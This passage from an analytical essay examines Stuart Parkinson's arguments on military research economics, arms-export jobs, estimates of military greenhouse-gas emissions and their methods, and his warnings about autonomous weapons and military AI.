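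These are reasons to doubt that Britain needs much more weaponry for its own protection. They do not answer the strongest argument for rearming, which is that Ukraine needed weapons at once and its allies had to make them. In *Militarising research* Parkinson called for "broader efforts to improve international security" but did not explain how they would stop an army that had already crossed a border. A year before the invasion, he had pointed to a longer-term answer, an "Alternative Security Review" by a network to which SGR belongs, according to Glenton (2021) in the left-wing outlet The Canary.

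Economists disagree with SGR about the economic benefits of military research. Langley had concluded that its civilian spin-offs were disappointing for the money spent. But Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK* describes American research in which each extra pound of military spending eventually adds more than a pound to national income, though only after about six years. It also cites international studies in which a 10 per cent rise in public defence R&D goes with a 5 per cent rise in private investment, which suggests that military research attracts private money rather than crowding it out.

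SGR's case depends on a different comparison, between military R&D and the same sum spent on civilian R&D. *The False Promise of Defence as Prosperity*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), criticises economic debate for often leaving out such comparisons. RUSI is a defence think tank that does not oppose military spending as such, so its view that defence is a poor way to create growth and jobs carries some weight.

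### Would fewer arms exports mean more jobs?

Parkinson's best-known answer on jobs comes from the 2014 blog post *Interview with Dr Stuart Parkinson, head of scientists for global responsibility*. The blogger, apparently drawing on *Offensive Insecurity*, reported that a team including Ministry of Defence economists had calculated that halving Britain's arms exports would lead to "over 30% more jobs" within five years, because civilian industry would use the arms workers' advanced skills. Parkinson added that SGR did not simply want to make arms workers unemployed, and that he wanted the government to move its funds from the arms industry, which needs a lot of capital for each job, into renewable energy.

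The calculation comes from *The economic costs and benefits of UK defence exports* (Chalmers, Davies and colleagues, 2002), written by two ministry economists and two independent ones. They estimated that halving arms exports would eliminate about 49,000 defence jobs and create about 67,000 others over five years. The blogger's figure is therefore correct, as 37 per cent more jobs would be created than lost.

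The explanation given for these job figures is faulty. In a written answer to the House of Lords (Hansard, 2002), the defence minister Lord Bach said the new jobs would be less skilled and pay on average only about 70 per cent as much. At that rate, 67,000 new jobs would pay slightly less in total than the 49,000 old ones. Bach added that the estimate of new jobs depended heavily on the economists' assumptions. During the change, defence workers would lose between £735 million and £1,260 million, while other workers would gain between £445 million and £695 million. Bach was defending government policy, but he was quoting the economists' estimates. The explanation may be the blogger's, since it does not appear in Parkinson's quoted words.

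The study also fits Parkinson's proposal poorly. He wanted to move public money into renewables, but Chalmers and colleagues looked at a fall in sales to foreign buyers, which frees no public money. They expected the government to lose between £40 million and £100 million a year, and the economy to bear a one-off cost of between £0.9 billion and £1.4 billion.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, suggests that the economists overestimated these costs. According to its *Special Treatment*, they used low estimates for some of the subsidies that arms exporters receive and counted no R&D subsidy, so they may have underestimated what the government would save. Sharp (2005), by contrast, argued in *The economic costs and benefits of UK defence exports: a comment* that Britain might also suffer modest lasting losses, because its arms companies can charge some foreign customers high prices.

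Chalmers and colleagues concluded that halving arms exports would have fairly small and mostly temporary economic effects, and that the decision should rest mainly on non-economic factors. This helps Parkinson's case more than the job count does, because if jobs and revenue are a weak reason to keep exporting arms, the decision depends on security and human rights, which have always been his main arguments.

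## What has he argued about military carbon emissions and military AI?

Since 2020 Parkinson has combined his two subjects, climate and the military, in a series of estimates of the greenhouse gas emissions of armed forces and their suppliers. Few governments publish usable figures. In 1997 governments left military activities out of the Kyoto Protocol's targets at the demand of the United States, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 made reporting military emissions voluntary. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Linsey Cottrell of the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, told MPs that the UN asks about 40 industrialised countries for annual data on military fuel, but fewer than half provide good separate figures.

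Supply chains are a second difficulty. Armed forces that report their emissions at all usually count the fuel they burn and the electricity they buy, but leave out the emissions from making their aircraft, ships and ammunition, and from mining the metals that go into them. Parkinson calls the total, including suppliers' emissions, the military's carbon footprint.

### Britain and the European Union

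Parkinson began with the British military in *The Environmental Impacts of the UK Military Sector* (2020), which SGR published with the investigative website Declassified UK. He first calculated the Ministry of Defence's own emissions. The main text of its annual report gave 0.94 million tonnes, which covered only part of its bases and buildings. An annex gave data on fuel for aircraft, ships and vehicles, but no total. Parkinson multiplied the fuel use by the government's standard emission factors, then added international business travel and the missing fifth of the estate. His total for 2017–18 was 3.03 million tonnes, more than three times the ministry's figure. Even on the narrower official count, the ministry produced half of central government's reported emissions that year, according to the National Audit Office's *Environmental Sustainability Overview Summary* (2020).

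To estimate the arms industry's emissions, he multiplied the worldwide emissions of each of 25 large suppliers by the military share of its sales and the British share of its workforce. He could not find published totals for five of the companies, so he assumed that four of them had the same emissions per employee as BAE Systems. The average was 10.7 tonnes per employee, which he applied to the 115,000 private-sector jobs that depended on ministry spending. With exports and indirect jobs included, emissions within Britain and from its forces abroad came to about 6.5 million tonnes, or 1.4 per cent of the national total.

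To include foreign suppliers as well, he switched to an estimate by researchers at Lancaster University that each pound of British military spending causes 0.244 kilograms of emissions. He multiplied this by the £45.2 billion that Britain reported to NATO for 2018, which gave a carbon footprint of 11.0 million tonnes. The method is simple, but it applies one average to everything, including military pensions, which NATO counts as defence spending. At the same rate, the ministry's own budget of £36.6 billion would give 8.9 million tonnes.

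The Left group in the European Parliament then commissioned *Under the Radar* (2021), for which Parkinson and Cottrell gathered government and industry data on the EU as a whole and its six largest military spenders (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain). They estimated a carbon footprint of 24.8 million tonnes for 2019. In *Transparency and public reporting of military GHG emissions*, Daly and Wallace (2021), two Irish members of the group, asked the European Commission about the lack of public reporting and compared the footprint to the emissions of about 14 million cars. The defence publisher Janes (2021) noted that Parkinson and Cottrell considered their estimate conservative because the data were so poor.

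### How they reached 5.5 per cent of world emissions

Parkinson and Cottrell's best-known figure comes from *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022). They put the carbon footprint of the world's militaries at about 5.5 per cent of global emissions, within a range of 3.3 to 7.0 per cent. If the militaries were a country, only China, the United States and India would have a larger footprint.

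At the launch, Parkinson explained in *Estimating global military carbon emissions* (2022) that they had rejected three starting points: countries' official reports to the UN, military spending and numbers of vehicles. They chose the number of personnel, which is available for every major military. For each region they calculated

F = e × p × (1 + r) × s

where F is the carbon footprint, e is the annual emissions from military bases per member of the armed forces, and p is the number of active personnel. The ratio r compares emissions from aircraft, ships and vehicles with those from bases, and s is a multiplier that adds the supply chain. The published formula has r in place of 1 + r, but the published results fit only the version given here.

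They found credible data on emissions from bases for only three countries: 5.0 tonnes per head in Britain, 5.1 in Germany and 12.9 in the United States. They estimated the rest by judgement, giving Russia the American figure because of its climate and carbon-heavy economy, Asia a value halfway between the American and European figures, and sub-Saharan Africa half the European one. They used Germany's 0.7 as the low case for r and Britain's 2.6, which reflects its large air force and navy, as the high case. They used 5.8 for s everywhere.

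For North America, 1.45 million personnel at 13 tonnes each gives about 19 million tonnes from bases. Multiplying by 3.6 to include aircraft, ships and vehicles brings the total to 68 million. Multiplying again by 5.8 gives just over 390 million, close to the published high estimate.

| Region | Personnel (millions) | Base emissions per head (tonnes) | Carbon footprint (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
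| Asia and Oceania | 9.33 | 9 | 833 to 1,766 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.53 | 9 | 226 to 480 |
| North America | 1.45 | 13 | 187 to 396 |
| Russia and Eurasia | 1.44 | 13 | 185 to 392 |
| Europe | 1.96 | 5 | 97 to 206 |
| Latin America | 1.52 | 5 | 76 to 160 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.59 | 2.5 | 40 to 84 |
| World | 19.82 | | 1,644 to 3,484 |

The middle of the world range is 2,564 million tonnes, about 5 per cent of global emissions. Parkinson and Cottrell chose a higher figure of 2,750 million tonnes, or 5.5 per cent. They did not find the low end credible because so many armed forces rely on weapons that use a lot of energy.

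### How firm is the figure?

The supply-chain multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate. The militaries' own operations produce only about 1 per cent of world emissions, so more than four-fifths of the headline figure depends on the multiplier, which is based on Britain alone. Parkinson's 2020 report implied a multiplier of 3.6. He and Cottrell later learned that the Lancaster estimate had included only 62 per cent of the British military's operational emissions, so they divided 3.6 by 0.62 to get 5.8. This assumes that the estimate had missed the same proportion of supply-chain emissions, and they do not explain why it would have. If it missed only the military's own fuel and electricity, they should have added those tonnes back, which gives a multiplier of about 4. The world figure would then be about 4 per cent, roughly level with Russia's emissions. Parkinson and Cottrell compared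 5.8 with figures for civilian industries, but these range from 2.5 for transport services to 8.7 for manufacturing, and almost any plausible multiplier would fall within that range.

Asia and Oceania account for half the world total, but none of the data on bases comes from there. If Asian bases emitted as little per head as European ones, the 5.5 per cent would fall to about 4.3 per cent.

Estimating emissions from headcount also works badly for large, poor armies. North Korea has 1.28 million military personnel, and the Asian rate would give them a carbon footprint of 114 to 241 million tonnes. The whole country emits only about 100 million tonnes, going by the share of world emissions that Parkinson and Cottrell list for it. They applied the method to regions, where such errors may partly cancel out, but they also recommended it for filling gaps in national data.

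Their earlier British and EU studies provide another check, together giving about 36 million tonnes, while the global method gives at least 97 million for Europe. Including Turkey in the region explains less than a third of the gap, and the higher multiplier explains some of the rest. The global method still seems to produce larger numbers than the more detailed studies.

Other omissions lowered the estimate. Parkinson and Cottrell left out the effects of fighting, such as fuel depot fires and the rebuilding of cities, and the extra warming that aircraft cause at high altitude, so they called their estimate conservative. That may be right for the total effect of militaries on the climate, but it is doubtful for the footprint they set out to measure.

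A week before the launch, a comment in *Nature* put the military's share at about 1 to 5 per cent, according to Newcastle University's *Military emissions must be reported* (2022). Parkinson co-wrote the comment, according to Lancaster University's *Military emissions must be reported*, yet his own headline figure was slightly above that range. The share is probably a few per cent, which is enough to support his main demand that armed forces count and publish their emissions.

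### Evidence to Parliament

Parkinson and Cottrell gave evidence to the Commons Defence Committee on 24 January 2023. Parkinson said that the Ministry of Defence published more than most militaries but set targets only for its estate, while about two-thirds of its direct emissions came from equipment. When Mark Francois, a Conservative MP, asked for the ministry's best example of a significant cut, Parkinson could not give one. He said military emissions had fallen by 54 per cent between 2010 and 2020, but mainly because of spending cuts, fewer personnel and cleaner electricity from the national grid. In 2020, however, he had listed the ministry's energy-saving programmes among the main causes.

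Several MPs objected to targets. Richard Drax asked how targets fitted with the ability to fight a war, and Derek Twigg asked why Britain should spend scarce military resources on emissions when Russia would not. Francois remarked that abolishing the armed forces would cut emissions to almost nothing, but might also end freedom and democracy. Parkinson replied that the country needed to know the figures even if the military could not cut them, because civilians would then have to cut more. He suggested that the ministry could join the UK's emissions trading scheme, or average its emissions over five years to allow for a war. He also asked what size of military was reasonable "in a climate-constrained world", but did not try to answer that question at the hearing.

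In May he followed up with *UK military GHG emissions and the Greening Government Commitments* (2023), a short paper on the ministry's target of cutting overall estate emissions by 30 per cent between 2017–18 and 2025. He calculated that cleaner electricity from the national grid would cut them by 32 per cent even if the ministry did nothing.

The committee adopted this argument in its August report, *Defence and Climate Change* (2023). It called the targets "insufficiently demanding" and pointed out that government departments had an average target of 49 per cent. But the MPs went slightly further than Parkinson's evidence allowed. They wrote that the ministry could apparently meet its targets entirely through cleaner grid electricity. That would not help it meet a second target, a 10 per cent cut in direct emissions, which covers fuel burned on the estate. They also quoted a footprint of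 13 million tonnes from a January 2020 article by Parkinson, although he had reduced the figure to 11 million that May.

The committee did not accept everything, and thought a rigid plan for cutting emissions across all military activities would be inappropriate because nobody can predict when the forces will have to fight. But it wanted independent checks on the figures, a return to separate annual sustainability reports, and targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, an international scheme Parkinson had recommended.

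The government rejected all three in its reply, which the committee published as its *First Special Report* (2023). The ministry said its activities were too large and complex for independent verification, and that science-based targets could distort decisions about military equipment. Grant Shapps, the defence secretary, called national defence an "immovable red line". But the ministry agreed with Parkinson on the central fact that its past emissions cuts had come mainly from having fewer buildings and from cleaner grid electricity. It had also begun to publish a wider emissions total, 3.34 million tonnes for 2021–22, which still excluded emissions from its industrial suppliers.

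Parkinson returned to the subject in a policy brief by Neimark (2024), *Confronting military greenhouse gas emissions*. He wrote that most militaries had no strategy for cutting emissions, and that the others focused on technology that would preserve their advantage in battle. He suggested tackling the causes of conflict and limiting the size of armed forces. More recent work on the subject includes a comparison of 11 studies of how military spending affects emissions (September 2025), a report on under-reporting (November 2025) and a study of 26 nations' military climate plans (July 2026).

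### Autonomous weapons and the 2018 survey

Parkinson has written much less about artificial intelligence. His main early text on it is *Artificial intelligence* (2018), a briefing that Andrew Simms wrote with him. Simms and Parkinson warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. They thought such weapons would spread from states to armed groups, as cheap drones could, and that someone could combine a drone with facial recognition to make an assassination tool. They also distrusted promises of quick, precise wars, noting that strategists before 1914 had wrongly expected railways and fast-firing artillery to make wars short.

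Their most serious concern was accidental nuclear war. The United States and Russia keep hundreds of nuclear weapons ready to launch as soon as sensors detect an attack, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. Malware that used machine learning could corrupt the information behind that decision. Physical isolation from the internet would not guarantee protection, because the Stuxnet virus had reached isolated Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010.

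Simms and Parkinson asked for a ban on developing and deploying autonomous weapons, with British support at the UN, and for a rule that 20 per cent of AI research budgets should go to assessing benefits and harms. They did not explain how they chose 20 per cent.

SGR also polled its members and supporters, and 82 people replied. Of these, 97 per cent saw a medium or high chance of things going badly wrong with autonomous weapons, compared with 84 per cent for driverless cars and 82 per cent for digital assistants. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to give companies more power over citizens, 96 per cent wanted more regulation, and 82 per cent expected a dystopian future.

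Simms and Parkinson described the poll as "an expert sounding", which is too strong. Fewer than one in ten of SGR's 750 members took part, and those who did had chosen to join a campaigning group and then to answer its poll. Many members are scientists or engineers in fields other than AI, and 16 per cent are associates who may have no technical background. The poll is a fair guide to opinion among SGR's more active supporters, but not among AI specialists.

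The Ministry of Defence made the case for military AI in its 2022 *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It expects AI to speed up decisions, save money and take over dangerous tasks from people, and it fears falling behind adversaries who adopt the technology first. It also says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry and SGR therefore both reject weapons with no human control, but they disagree about how much control is enough and whether Britain needs a new treaty to guarantee it.

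### "Polluter and cyber elites"

In a talk to SGR's conference on 15 October 2025, *Polluter and cyber elites* (2025), Parkinson connected AI with his work on climate and the military. By the "polluter elite" he meant the heads of fossil-fuel and other high-carbon companies, the richest consumers and their political supporters. The "cyber elite" were the heads of companies in AI, social media, cryptocurrencies and automated weapons, again with their supporters. He argued that the two groups were moving closer together politically because they shared three interests:

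- **High energy use.** Fossil-fuel companies profit from it, and data centres need it. He cited a projection by the International Energy Agency that data centres would use 130 per cent more electricity in 2030 than in 2024.
- **Deregulation.** One group wants fewer climate rules, and the other wants fewer rules on AI, online content and data centres.
- **Militarisation.** Warships and combat aircraft run on oil, armed forces increasingly buy AI and drones, and both industries profit.

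Parkinson's evidence for an alliance came mostly from the United States. He noted that oil and gas companies had given Donald Trump's 2024 campaign 18 times as much as Kamala Harris's, and that Elon Musk had given Trump $119 million. These donations show that some leaders of both industries backed the same candidate, but not that they worked together. The first shared interest is also weaker than it looks, because fossil-fuel companies gain from high energy prices, while technology companies have to buy energy. Parkinson himself listed rising energy costs as a threat to technology companies' profits.

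Parkinson said that attempts to bring new technologies under arms control were "bogged down in negotiations", and blamed a lack of co-operation between the major powers. That was fair at the time. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drawing up rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The ban that Simms and Parkinson wanted in 2018 is still a long way off.

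Parkinson also said that technology companies had now discarded their earlier commitments to minimise military work, and referred his audience to examples in an article by an SGR colleague, P. Inglesant, *Responsible AI: are governments and corporations giving up?* (2025). As a general statement this is too sweeping. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances from the Pentagon that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic was willing to work for the military within limits, but it defended those limits even though it was penalised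 for doing so, and the pressure to drop them came from a government, not from the company's own leaders.
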